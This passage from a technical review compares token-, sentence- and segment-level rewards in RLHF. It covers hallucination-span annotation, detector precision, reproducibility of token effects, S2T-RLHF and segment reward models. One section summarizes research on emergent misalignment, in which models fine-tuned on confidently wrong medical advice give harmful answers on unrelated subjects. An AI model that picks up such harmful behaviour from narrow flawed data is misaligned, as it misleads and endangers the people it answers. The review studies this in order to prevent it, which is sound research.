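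The guidelines for the reports called for the longest continuous span, meaning the whole fact rather than a single word. BALTO's evaluator instead quotes the smallest wrong part of a claim. A detector trained under one rule would look inaccurate when graded under the other, even if it found every error.

The table shows the highest F1 that any of the six models reached against the human marks.

| Task | Human annotators | Same category required | Category ignored |
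|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in reports | Crowdworkers who had passed a test | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Errors in translations | Professional translators | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Propaganda techniques | Experts | 0.14 | 0.34 |

On the reports, the strongest models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with one another. The models date from early 2025. Newer ones may well be better, but the improvement would be hard to detect because the crowdworkers' marks are so inconsistent.

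The researchers then judged individual marks by hand. They accepted 49.5% of 216 marks by models and 45% of 108 marks by crowdworkers as fully correct. They rejected 26% of the model marks and 29% of the crowdworker marks, and most of the others were partly right or had the wrong category. The accepted model marks overlapped with the human annotators' marks by only 24%, or by 51% if the category didn't have to match. So a detector can find a real error and still lose points because the human annotator missed it.

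In the translations, some models marked far more than people did. The professional translators left 66% of the texts unmarked, whereas Llama 3.3 left only 6% unmarked and made three times as many marks in total. If its marks were penalties, nearly every translation would receive one. Kasner and colleagues also advise against using spans for omissions or overall style, so this kind of test gives little evidence about whether a critic can locate a condescending tone.

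Agreement is much higher when the question is narrower. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first wrong token in failed answers from small Qwen3 models. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, following instructions and operating simulated apps. Four larger models each proposed a token, and their proposals agreed to within three tokens more than 86% of the time. When at least two agreed, human reviewers approved the choice in more than 86% of cases.

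This was easier than marking errors from scratch because everyone knew that the answer had failed, and the reviewers saw a proposal before they judged it. The test also allowed a margin of three tokens on either side, which is small in a long solution but would cover seven of the ten tokens in the Lyon answer. The result supports using models to find roughly where the error is in an answer known to be bad. A token critic also has to decide whether there is an error at all and give neighbouring tokens different scores.

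### Why a good detector can penalize mostly sound tokens

Errors are usually rare, which makes precision hard to achieve. In BALTO's pilot, 2.77% of tokens were hallucinated. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such tokens and falsely marks 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 tokens, 277 are wrong, and the detector catches 249 of them. It also marks 486 of the 9,723 sound tokens. Only 249 of the 735 tokens it penalizes are wrong, or 34%. In general, if a share p of tokens is wrong,

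precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

The next table keeps recall at 90% and varies the other two numbers.

| False-alarm rate | Precision if 2.77% of tokens are wrong | Precision if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 15% |
| 1% | 72% | 48% |
| 0.3% | 90% | 75% |

The same detector becomes less precise as the policy improves, because the policy makes fewer errors while the detector keeps flagging sound text. BALTO's evaluator is much better than the detector in the example. The human check of its marks implies a precision of roughly 77% if true and false claims are about equally long. To reach that precision at 90% recall, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%.

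Accuracy, the share of all tokens that a detector classifies correctly, can be high even when precision is low. The detector with a precision of 34% has an accuracy of 95%, which is below the 97% that a detector would get by never marking any token.

Token accuracy can be high even when a classifier is bad at finding false tokens. In a University of Potsdam master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) trained classifiers on a language model's activations to find altered facts in ReFact, a set of long texts with false details hidden in them. Every classifier labelled 95% to 96% of the tokens correctly, but the best F1 was 0.35. Only about 4% of tokens in ReFact are labelled false, so a classifier that marked no tokens as false would also be about 96% accurate. When Preiß removed a component that makes the labels of neighbouring tokens fit together,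 accuracy stayed at 95% to 96% while the average F1 fell to 0.03.

The labels may partly explain the poor results. ReFact's developers altered whole sentences and phrases, and Preiß points out that the spans labeled false include harmless words, such as introductory phrases. A classifier that marked only the false detail would lose recall for leaving those words unmarked. Preiß also trained each classifier for this task only once.

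### Can another model see the error better?

A probe usually reads the activations of the model that wrote the text. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tested whether the activations of a different model reading the same text give the probe better information. They distinguished the first token of each false span from the tokens that continue it, because the answer goes wrong at the first token.

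Continuing tokens are easier to detect, but the scores can overstate how well the detector works. On answers by TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the best F1 for these tokens was 0.80. They made up 57% of the text, so marking every token would have given an F1 of 0.73.

First tokens are much rarer, with 57 among the 11,914 tokens in a set of Mistral-7B's answers. Gupta and Buscaldi measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds and would be 0.005 for random guessing. The best classifier using Mistral's own activations reached 0.221, and the best one using SmolLM2, a model a quarter of Mistral's size, reached 0.242.

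The gap is too small to show that the outside model is better. The classifier on Mistral's activations found about 12 of the 57 tokens, with 17 false alarms, while the classifier on SmolLM2's found about 11, with 14 false alarms. With two simpler classifiers, Mistral's own activations gave better results. Gupta and Buscaldi call the evidence preliminary because it comes from one pair of models and one random seed.

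Using activations from outside models helped more with SmolLM2's own answers. The best F1 for first tokens rose from 0.35 with SmolLM2's activations to 0.51 with those of Gemma 4 E2B. Gemma is the more capable model, though, so the gain may arise because its activations encode more of the relevant facts.

Because an outside model does about as well, reward designers might be able to replace the frozen copy of the policy that Prasad and colleagues used with a smaller model, which would need less compute. However, most of the classifiers in this study read the text in both directions, so a token's score can depend on the words after it. Summing such scores into returns can bias the update, for the same reason as with ABC and SCAR.

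### What a replaced token can show

Annotators mark words they judge to be wrong. Replacing those words and continuing the text measures their effect on the outcome, which can give a different result. Suppose a policy always follows "in Lyon" with "or rather, in Paris". An annotator may well mark "Lyon", but if the reward depends only on the final city given, replacing "Lyon" with "Paris" doesn't change the reward.

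Words can also lower the chance of success without being an error. Suppose a policy solves an equation correctly 40% of the time by a long method and 90% of the time by a short one. If it chooses the long method and then makes an arithmetic slip, an annotator would mark the slip, because choosing the long method is not an error. Yet replacing the words that introduced the long method with words that introduce the short one would raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points. An advantage should reflect this effect, but a reader who wants to know which statement is false needs the annotator's mark.

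Tan and colleagues required both kinds of evidence. After locating the first wrong token, they looked for a replacement that put the answer back on a correct path. They also required the model to have preferred the wrong token by a factor of at least 2.7. In mathematics, 41% of failures passed the whole procedure, compared with 21% in following instructions, 20% in programming and 17% in the app tasks.

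Cases like "Lyon", where the judges agree on the word and replacing it fixes the answer, were a minority on all four kinds of task. These shares don't measure how often changing a single token can fix an answer, because some cases dropped out for other reasons, such as a weak preference for the wrong token. The models were also small and might have made a new mistake after the correction.

### How repeatable the replacement test is

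Measuring a token's effect requires restarting the model in the middle of a response. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested how much the result depends on the way researchers do this. The estimate for a token is

effect = average score of K continuations from the actual token − average score of K continuations from the best alternative

with a score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The main experiment used four continuations on each side and problems from GSM8K.

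As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. Researchers usually restart it by feeding in the text so far, which makes the model compute these results again. The new results differ slightly because computers round as they add, and the order in which they add depends on how the software groups the work, including which other requests it processes at the same time. If two tokens are about equally likely, this difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

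To separate the effect of feeding the text in again from other noise, Matteson generated every set of continuations three times with the same random seeds:

- The first pass resumed from the results stored while the model was writing.
- The second pass repeated the first exactly, so any disagreement between them is noise in the measurement itself.
- The third pass cleared the stored results and fed the text in again.

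Matteson then counted how often the estimate changed between positive, zero and negative, leaving out tokens for which every pass gave zero. In the main experiment, the exact repeat changed 15.1% of the estimates and re-feeding changed 33.8%. Across six configurations and three models, exact repeats changed 9% to 23%, and re-feeding changed 14 to 28 percentage points more. Counting only tokens with a non-zero estimate in the first pass reduces this difference to 7 to 21 points.

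Most changes were to or from zero. If three of four continuations succeed on each side, the estimate is 0, and one different result makes it 0.25 or −0.25. The estimate flipped between helpful and harmful in 3.9% of cases with re-feeding and 1.1% with exact repeats. The changes had no clear direction, so an average over many tokens should be largely unaffected.

Choosing individual tokens is less safe. Some methods train only on "critical" tokens, whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. Matteson imitated these methods by selecting every token with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction. In the main experiment, 68% of the tokens selected in either the first pass or the re-feeding pass were selected in both. For the exact repeat, this share was 84%.

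When Matteson ran the model with software that always adds numbers in the same order, all three passes gave identical results. This confirms that rounding caused the disagreement, at least in the one configuration tested. Using such software is a simple fix, though it makes the model run more slowly.

A repeatable estimate can still be inaccurate, however. If each continuation succeeds half the time, four on each side give the estimate a standard error of

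√(0.25/4 + 0.25/4) = 0.35

The three passes don't reveal this error because they share the same random seeds. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 200 continuations on each side, or 400 per token. An apparent effect of 0.25 from four continuations is therefore weak evidence about that token, even if the software reproduces it exactly.

The percentages also apply only to close decisions. Matteson tested only tokens near the boundary of a storage block where the model's first choice was less than 2.7 times as likely as its second. In the Lyon example, "Paris" is 19 times as likely as "Lyon", so the sample would not have included the false city. Such a test can miss errors where the policy gives the wrong token a much higher probability than any other, and errors where it happens to sample an unlikely token.

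Matteson never repeated the re-feeding pass, so part of its extra disagreement could be variation from one such pass to the next. Another reason for caution is that Matteson develops a tool for saving a model's stored results. Matteson discloses this interest, and the paper's first recommendation is the software fix, which other people developed. The paper also recommends reporting the results of an exact repeat, which is close to what Zhang's survey advises and requires only one extra batch.

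### Whether value functions can rank the alternatives

Continuations can also be used to check PPO's value function. The case for token rewards depends partly on how accurate that function is. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues tested it on mathematical problems in *VinePPO* (2024). They had the policy propose several next steps from the same point in a solution, estimated the value of each step from many continuations, and found that the value function ranked the steps barely better than chance.

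This result is damaging for PPO because an advantage is a comparison between what the policy wrote and what it might have written. A value function can predict fairly well whether a problem is easy or hard and still be useless for choosing between two steps. The result helps explain why GRPO could drop the value function without obvious harm.

The test is from 2024 and covers reasoning steps in mathematics, so it doesn't show how well value functions do on tone or on long factual answers. It also doesn't show whether a learned token critic would rank the steps any better. VinePPO estimates values by averaging over new continuations, without a value function or a learned token critic. It restarts the model by feeding the text back in, but Matteson's results suggest that this does little harm to averages.

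### Leaving the suspected tokens out of training

Marks and replacements concern the text of an answer, but what a model learns from a token may matter more for training. Researchers can test this by removing the token from the training loss. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) did this for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow, flawed data starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. The data were 6,849 medical questions with fluent but wrong advice.

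TAME started with a model that other researchers had already trained to imitate bad examples, and scored each response token by the log-ratio of its probability after that training to its probability before. It is one of the few causal tests of which tokens log-ratios identify, although the model was trained by ordinary imitation, not DPO. TAME uses the ratio after training has finished, which avoids the shifts in token credit that Se-DPO found early in training.

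Masud and Parvez then trained new, smaller models on the same text. In one version, they masked the 40% of response tokens with the highest scores, as TOSS does, and in another they masked a random 40%. Each model answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the share of answers that were coherent but clearly misaligned.

| Training | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
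|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All response tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Masking the highest-scoring tokens almost eliminated the misalignment in both models, while masking random tokens did not clearly reduce it. The scores thus identified a set of tokens that mattered for the misalignment, but that set contains two fifths of all the tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular token was responsible.

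The random mask is also a weak control. Training raises the probability of unexpected tokens most, and the scores correlated at 0.68 with how unexpected a token was to the original model. Masking the highest-scoring 40% therefore removed much more of what there was to learn than masking a random 40% did. The model might have stayed aligned because it learned less from the bad advice.

Masud and Parvez offer some evidence against this explanation. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on bad advice they had kept out of training. Compared with random masking, masking the highest-scoring tokens raised the Llama model's perplexity by a factor of 3.7 on words that express certainty, but only by a factor of 1.3 on medical terms. The model had evidently still learned the medical vocabulary. But it could have done so without learning the false advice, so the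 evidence is inconclusive.

The high-scoring tokens differed from those an annotator would be likely to mark. In the Llama model, words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe" were common among them, while medical terms were rare. A doctor checking the advice would instead mark the treatment or dose that was wrong. Masud and Parvez suggest that the misalignment comes more from unwarranted confidence than from false content.

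If that is right, a critic trained on factual errors could mark every false claim correctly and still miss the tokens that do the most damage in training, but the evidence is thin. In Qwen, the surplus of confident words largely disappeared when the researchers compared tokens that were equally unexpected. They never masked the confident words alone, and they ran each version of the training only once. They leave for future work a mask matched for how unexpected the tokens are, which would show whether the scores identify anything more specific than the tokens with the most left to learn.

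## Training runs that compare tokens, sentences and whole responses

A scorer that is unreliable on single tokens may still be reliable enough on sentences. The best size for the scored unit therefore depends on how noisy the scores are. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, write the trade-off as a formula. If a designer cuts a text into K units and gives every token its unit's reward, then

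error = sum over tokens of (true token reward − unit reward)² + c² × K

where c² is the variance of the noise. Smaller units bring each token's reward closer to its true value, but they add noise because there are more of them. Counting the noise once per unit is correct if a unit's score averages the scores of its tokens and their errors are independent. If neighbouring tokens share the same error, merging them helps less.

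In the Lyon answer, the true reward is −1 for "Lyon" and 0 for the other nine tokens. Four ways of cutting it give these errors:

| Units | K | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 0.90 + c² |
| Tower, place and date phrases | 3 | 0.67 + 3c² |
| Single tokens | 10 | 10c² |
| "Lyon", the text before it and the text after it | 3 | 3c² |

Among tokens, phrases and the whole answer, tokens are best when c is below 0.31, the whole answer is best when c is above 0.34, and phrases are best only in the narrow range between. Placing boundaries around "Lyon" works better than tokens or phrases at any level of noise, and better than the whole answer until c reaches 0.67. The position of the boundaries can therefore matter more than their number, but placing them this well requires already knowing where the error is.

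### How S2T-RLHF divides a score

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that sentences are the right starting point for assigning rewards. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, but rarely judge single tokens. Token rewards derived from such judgements are more fine-grained than the judgements, so they can amplify the reward model's noise. The method first divides the score among sentences, then makes limited adjustments within each sentence. It needs no new labels and leaves the reward model unchanged.

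To find the sentence shares, the method makes up to three damaged versions of each sentence, each with one word deleted, and has the reward model score the response with each version. A regression relates the changes in score to the changes in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The result is an influence vector v for each sentence. The shares then come from Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. If M is the table of products between all pairs of influence vectors, the method looks for positive coefficients β such that

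(Mβ)ᵢ × βᵢ = 1 for every sentence i

and gives sentence i a share in proportion to (Mβ)ᵢ.

In the simplest case, the influence vectors are at right angles to one another, and each sentence's share is proportional to the length of its vector, which measures how strongly the score reacts to edits in that sentence. The share doesn't depend on whether the sentence raises or lowers the score. A sentence that greatly improves an answer can therefore get as large a share as one that ruins it, and if the whole answer scored badly, both receive a large part of the penalty.

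Within each sentence, a small network reads the internal state at each token and outputs positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying them by the sentence's share gives a weight w for every token, and the update uses

token advantage = response advantage × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(w / average w)]

where "clip" cuts off extreme values and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* mixes a fixed part and a variable part in the same way.

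Suppose the policy writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon. It opened in 1889." and gets an advantage of −1. Counting full stops, the sentences have seven and five tokens. Suppose also that their shares of the weight are 0.7 and 0.3. In the first sentence, "Lyon" gets 0.4 of the sentence's weight and the other six tokens get 0.1 each. The second sentence's weight is split equally among its tokens. With λ at 0.5 and a cap of 2, the advantages are −1.5 for "Lyon", −0.92 for each other token in its sentence and −0.86 for each token in the true sentence. S2T-RLHF can vary the size of the penalty, but it still penalizes every token in a response with a negative advantage.

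The limits reduce the variance of the update in this example. With uncorrelated noise, the variance is again proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 12 for equal weights, 18.1 for the uneven weights without the limits and 11.0 with them. Without the limits, "Lyon" would get −3.36, which would help if the weights are right and do harm if they aren't. The limits reduce the possible harm but also lose some of the possible benefit.

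The small network is trained together with the policy, on the policy's own loss, and nothing in that training requires it to find the tokens at fault. Under the loss as Chen and colleagues print it, the network can lower the loss on a bad response by moving weight to the tokens to which the policy gave the lowest probability, whether or not they were wrong. Training the network in advance didn't improve stability. Chen and colleagues conclude that the stability comes from the structure and its limits, not from what the network learns.

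### What the two judges preferred

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B as the policy and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model. PPO trained a small set of added parameters on prompts from HH-RLHF. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary PPO, ABC, SCAR and two reduced versions of their own method. The sentence-only version divides each sentence's share equally among its tokens. The token-only version keeps the small network but gives every sentence the same share.

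GPT-4o-mini and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma reward model judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the full method won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Opponent | GPT-4o-mini, won / lost | Reward model, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, whole response | 53.0 / 36.5 | 51.1 / 39.5 |
| ABC | 51.5 / 38.0 | 48.7 / 43.8 |
| SCAR | 48.1 / 43.1 | 45.8 / 44.1 |
| Sentence-only | 54.5 / 35.4 | 49.5 / 44.6 |
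| Token-only | 48.6 / 41.6 | 52.2 / 43.5 |

The full method clearly beat ordinary PPO, but it led SCAR by only 5.0 points with one judge and 1.7 with the other. On four sets of prompts from outside the training data, with the reward model as judge, the method beat PPO every time. But it lost three of the eight comparisons with ABC and SCAR, and won two others by less than a point. Its leads were larger with smaller policies. With Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, it led SCAR by 10 to 11 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

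The reduced versions of the method don't show that sentences produce better answers than tokens. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the full method led sentence-only by 19.1 points and token-only by 7.0, which suggests that the token weights accounted for most of the gain. With the reward model as judge, the leads were 4.9 and 8.7 points, which suggests that the sentence level contributed more. Because the direction changes with the judge, this comparison is weak evidence for either unit. In a further test, token-only led ordinary PPO by 12.6 points and sentence-only led it by 9.4, but that 3.2-point difference could easily be chance.

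### Stability and collapse

The evidence for sentence-level rewards is stronger on stability. Chen and colleagues measured how much PPO's objective changed from step to step and how far the policy moved from its starting point (KL divergence). All values in the table are averages multiplied by 1,000.

| Measure and training steps | PPO | Sentence-only | Token-only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
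| Change in objective, 0–1,000 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Change in objective, 5,000–6,000 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| KL divergence, 0–1,000 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| KL divergence, 5,000–6,000 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Early in training, the sentence-only objective fluctuated about a fifth as much as the token-only one, but by the end the difference had nearly disappeared. Ordinary PPO had the lowest spread of reward scores within a batch in both periods, and the full method had the highest at the end, so the full method did not do best on every measure.

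These averages cover three random seeds, but the paper's error ranges don't show how much the seeds differed. The early sentence-only average, for example, is reported as 1.3 ± 22. Three values that can't be negative and average 1.3 can't have a standard deviation above 2.3, so the range must describe something else, presumably the variation between steps.

Another test by Chen and colleagues casts doubt on the token-only comparison. Token-only gives every sentence the same share, so before the limits apply, each token in a 5-token sentence gets four times the weight of one in a 20-token sentence. Making the shares proportional to sentence length removes this effect and leaves only the token weights. When Chen and colleagues replaced Nash bargaining with proportional shares, the early change in the objective was 2.3, compared with 6.2 for token-only. Most of token-only's excess instability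 therefore came from giving long and short sentences equal shares. The remaining gap, between 2.3 and the full method's 1.0, is a fairer estimate of what the bargained sentence shares contribute.

The stress tests covered the first 500 updates at learning rates of 5, 8 and 10 millionths, compared with 3 millionths in the main experiment. Token-only moved away from the starting model fastest at all three rates, and its entropy (the variety of its output) fluctuated most. Its objective was often higher than the others' but less steady. Ordinary PPO, which uses a single score for the whole response, and sentence-only generally stayed closest to the starting model, even at the highest rate. Token-only also fluctuated most in a further test with a KL setting of 0.1. Chen and colleagues call this setting stricter, but their usual KL coefficient is 0.15, and a lower coefficient would normally mean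 a weaker penalty.

ABC and SCAR collapsed at the highest learning rate. Their training reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while the policy kept moving away from its starting point. ABC's KL divergence began to spike after about 450 steps. The full method stayed stable, whether or not the small network was trained in advance.

Chen and colleagues present this as an illustrative run and attribute the collapse to overly fine rewards. That is plausible, but S2T-RLHF also gives every token a weight, and ABC and SCAR lack its limit on how uneven the weights can get. The token-only version of S2T-RLHF has that limit, and at the same learning rate it drifted and fluctuated without a reported collapse. Applying the limit to ABC's weights would show whether the fineness of the rewards or the missing limit caused the collapse. The collapse also occurred at more than three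 times the usual learning rate, so it mainly shows that ABC and SCAR are more sensitive to the choice of learning rate.

### Segments of a few words

A more direct test trains a separate reward model for each size of unit. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for whole responses, sentences, tokens and short segments in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*. They used the model from before preference training to predict each next token and started a new segment wherever the prediction was uncertain, because the beginning of a phrase is usually harder to predict than the rest. In "The Eiffel Tower, in Lyon", a boundary might fall before "Eiffel" but probably not before "Tower". At the settings that worked best, segments averaged about three to seven words.

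The segment reward model learns from ordinary preference pairs, and a response's score is the average of its segment rewards. For PPO, each segment's reward is then divided equally among its tokens. The table shows the results for Phi3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' preference for long answers.

| Scored unit | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard (%) |
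|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 18.9 | 14.4 | 1,473 | 25.1 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 29.1 | 2,164 | 31.3 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.9 | 2,626 | 32.8 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.5 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| Token | 27.8 | 26.5 | 1,940 | 27.2 |

Segment-level rewards did best on every quality measure. Sentence-level rewards beat whole-response rewards on the raw win rate but lost on the length-controlled one, so their apparent advantage came with longer answers. Yin and colleagues ended a "sentence" at commas and colons as well as full stops, so the Lyon answer would count as three.

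Token rewards did better on two other models, for which Yin and colleagues report no sentence results. With Phi3.1-mini, training with whole-response, token and segment rewards gave Arena-Hard scores of 19.5%, 23.2% and 28.5%. With Llama-3-8B, the scores were 18.7%, 26.0% and 30.4%. Token rewards beat whole-response rewards on both models, which counts against a general claim that token rewards are too noisy to be useful. But segment rewards beat token rewards on all three models.

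*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares policies trained with sentence, token and whole-response reward models. The sentence reward is the change in the reward model's score from the start of the sentence to its end, multiplied by a learned weight. The weights are essential because equal weights would make the changes add up to an ordinary whole-response score. A separate model finds the sentence boundaries, since a full stop may also be a decimal point or part of a program.

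The policy was Llama-3.2-3B, and DeepSeek-V3 judged answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The sentence policy won 58.5% of comparisons against the whole-response policy, but only 51.4% after adjustment for length. With 805 prompts, a result within about 3.5 points of 50% could be chance. Against the token policy, adjusting for length raised the sentence policy's win rate from 53.4% to 62.8%. The sentence policy probably wrote longer answers than the whole-response policy and shorter ones than the token policy.

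Groups of tokens don't have to follow grammar or meaning. *MA-RLHF* (2024) combines tokens into larger "macro actions" so that PPO has fewer decisions to assign credit to. Chen and colleagues object that groups fixed in advance may fit a text's meaning poorly.

Li and colleagues use the token rewards to divide a response into segments. A new segment begins where the reward changes sharply from one token to the next, and a second threshold keeps small fluctuations from creating extra boundaries. Training uses only the segments whose reward has the same sign as the whole response's reward. If the Lyon answer is rejected and only "Lyon" has a negative reward, the other nine tokens are excluded from the loss.

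This can produce the well-placed boundaries from the opening example if the token rewards drop clearly at "Lyon". But Li and colleagues found that token rewards had 10 to 100 times the variance of whole-response signals, so many sharp changes may be noise. Their Qwen2-7B policies won up to 86% of comparisons with the untrained model, over 10% more than without the method, and improved by 1.3% on average on standard benchmarks. These gains show that masking parts of a response can help, but not how much of the benefit comes from masking segments instead of single tokens.

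### The same reward model with a different unit

When each unit has its own reward model, one policy may do better because its reward model was better, rather than because of the unit. For example, the sentence reward model of Qiu and colleagues was 2.7 points more accurate than the whole-response one on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. Qiu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues therefore each trained another policy with their new reward model, but combined its scores into a single score for the whole response.

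For sentences, the policy trained on a separate reward for each sentence won 55.8% of comparisons against the policy trained on the combined score, or 53.4% after adjustment for length. It also reached a higher reward in the same amount of training. For segments, the policy trained on separate rewards scored 31.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 34.0% on Arena-Hard, while the policy trained on one combined score got 27.2% and 30.9%. The combined score did no better than an ordinary whole-response reward model, so the gain in this set-up came from how PPO used the segment rewards rather than from a better judgement of the whole response.

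This is the best evidence here that smaller units help, but the runs differ in how the rewards are combined as well as where they are placed. The combined score of Yin and colleagues is the average of the segment rewards, while PPO with separate rewards maximises their sum. A response with twice as many equally good segments has the same average but twice the sum, so the two policies were trained on different objectives. The theorem of He and colleagues predicts equal average updates only if the single score is the sum of the separate rewards.

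Both papers also ran the reverse test, using a whole-response reward model to score parts of a response, and got poor results. When Yin and colleagues scored segments this way, the length-controlled win rate fell from 18.9% before PPO to 14.4%, and answers shrank to 691 characters. Qiu and colleagues scored each sentence by how much it changed the model's score, much as RED does for each token. The policy trained with their own sentence-level method beat the resulting policy in 76.5% of comparisons, or 59.5% after adjusting for length.

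Both teams take this as evidence that reward models trained on full responses score unfinished ones inaccurately. That fits the proof by Rashid and colleagues, but it may not fully explain the very short answers. If PPO added up raw scores for unfinished text instead of changes in score, every extra segment with a negative score would lower the total reward, and the policy could avoid this by stopping early. This would be the mistake of summing Q-values that Jia and colleagues warn about.

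### Are the comparisons fair?

Some choices in a training run matter more than the unit. Yin and colleagues rescale each segment's reward according to the segment's position in the response, because rewards near the beginning and the end have different averages and spreads. Using one average and one spread for all positions lowered the length-controlled win rate from 31.1% to 17.3%. Changing the unit moved this win rate by at most 5.5 points on the same model, Phi3-mini, and by at most 6.8 points on the other two models. They say they tuned the other policies enough for a fair comparison, but a slightly unsuitable scale for tokens or sentences could produce a gap as large as the one they report.

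Even the way a reward is spread within a segment changed the ranking on one test. Placing the whole segment reward on the last token gave 39.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 34.0% for splitting it equally. On the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, last-token placement gave 26.0% and the equal split 31.1%. Last-token placement also produced longer answers, so a judge's bias toward length could account for much of the difference.

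Using the same settings for every method isn't necessarily fair. Chen and colleagues gave all their methods the same learning rate and KL penalty, but a reward that varies more from token to token may need smaller steps. In the run they plot, the methods that ended with higher rewards had also moved further from the starting model. The full method ranked first on both measures, followed by token-only, sentence-only and ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO with a weaker KL penalty would also have moved further, and might have gained some of the same reward.

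Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline with REINFORCE++, which has no value function as they apply it. Their result therefore shows that sentence rewards can improve on copying one score to every token, but not that they improve on PPO with a good value function.

Training runs with the same number of steps can take different amounts of time. On the same GPU, a step took 11.7 seconds with ordinary PPO, 13.2 with ABC, 21.2 with S2T-RLHF and 27.0 with SCAR. Most of the extra time for S2T-RLHF goes into scoring the damaged sentences. Ordinary PPO could take 1.8 times as many steps as S2T-RLHF in the same time, and a comparison at equal steps can't show whether those extra steps would have improved it further.

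The judges may also share the biases of the training signal. The 7-billion-parameter reward model that judged S2T-RLHF belongs to the same family as the 2-billion-parameter model that trained it. All the policies in these comparisons had 9 billion parameters or fewer. Larger policies may make fewer obvious errors and write longer answers, which would change both the noise and the benefit of locating an error.

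These are general problems in research on credit assignment. Zhang's survey audits how 42 papers report their comparison methods, computing budgets, ablations, extra costs and uncertainty. It doesn't rank the methods, because their set-ups differ too much for the results to go into one table. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, and Zhang doesn't generalize from them to the whole field. But 32 of them propose methods for tasks where intermediate steps are hard to check, so for most of the audited methods there is no simple way to confirm that credit went to the right place.

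### A run that would isolate the unit

A cleaner experiment would train every policy with the same token critic, which scores each token based on the text so far, and vary only how the scores are grouped. One policy would receive a separate score for each token, and the others would receive the sum of the scores at the end of each segment, each sentence or the whole response. All would have the same information and the same total reward. If the algorithm uses returns, their average updates should also be the same, so any difference in learning would come from noise or from errors in the value function.

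A separate set of runs should use each unit's average score directly as the weight on its tokens, because Li and colleagues' formula describes this case. In these runs, the choice of unit can affect both what the policy learns and how fast it learns. Adding known amounts of noise to the critic would show whether larger units start to outperform smaller ones at the noise level the formula predicts.

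Two controls would help explain the results. The first would cut each text at random into as many pieces as it has sentences. If random pieces worked as well as sentences, the benefit would come from the number of units and not from their meaning. The second would shuffle the token weights within each response, so that the same weights were assigned to different tokens. If S2T-RLHF worked equally well with shuffled weights, its small network wouldn't be finding important tokens.

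Researchers comparing token, sentence and whole-response rewards should give each the same number of attempts to tune the learning rate, KL penalty and reward scale. They should then report results at equal training steps, equal computing time and equal KL divergence from the starting model. Judges from another model family should grade the answers with an adjustment for length, and people should check a sample.

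The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary by chance. If the win rate has a standard deviation of two points between seeds, detecting a true difference of three points with 80% probability would take about seven runs per unit, or 28 for four units. That is feasible for small policies. The tasks should cover both factual errors and faults such as a condescending tone, since the best unit may differ between them.

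## How noise and bias in token rewards affect training

A critic that scores one token in twenty incorrectly may do almost no harm or may ruin the policy, depending on which tokens are affected. If its score for the token "opened" is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, for reasons unrelated to the text, the error is random noise and averages out over many answers. If the score is always slightly too low, the critic is biased, and more answers won't correct the error. An error on a phrase the policy rarely writes can be harmless at first, but if the critic scores that phrase too high, training makes it more common each time the policy writes it.

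Bias is easy to miss early in training. Suppose the word "opened" should get a reward of 0, but the critic's score has a bias of −0.05 and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 answers containing the word, its average reward is −0.05 give or take 0.1, so the bias can't be distinguished from noise. After 10,000 answers, the average is −0.05 give or take 0.01. The bias is now clear, but the policy has been learning to avoid a harmless word the whole time.

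### Rewards that flip at random

El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, study noise in a simple form. A correct answer should get 1 and a wrong one 0, but the reward sometimes flips. If a wrong answer gets 1 with probability a, and a correct one gets 0 with probability b, then

average observed reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

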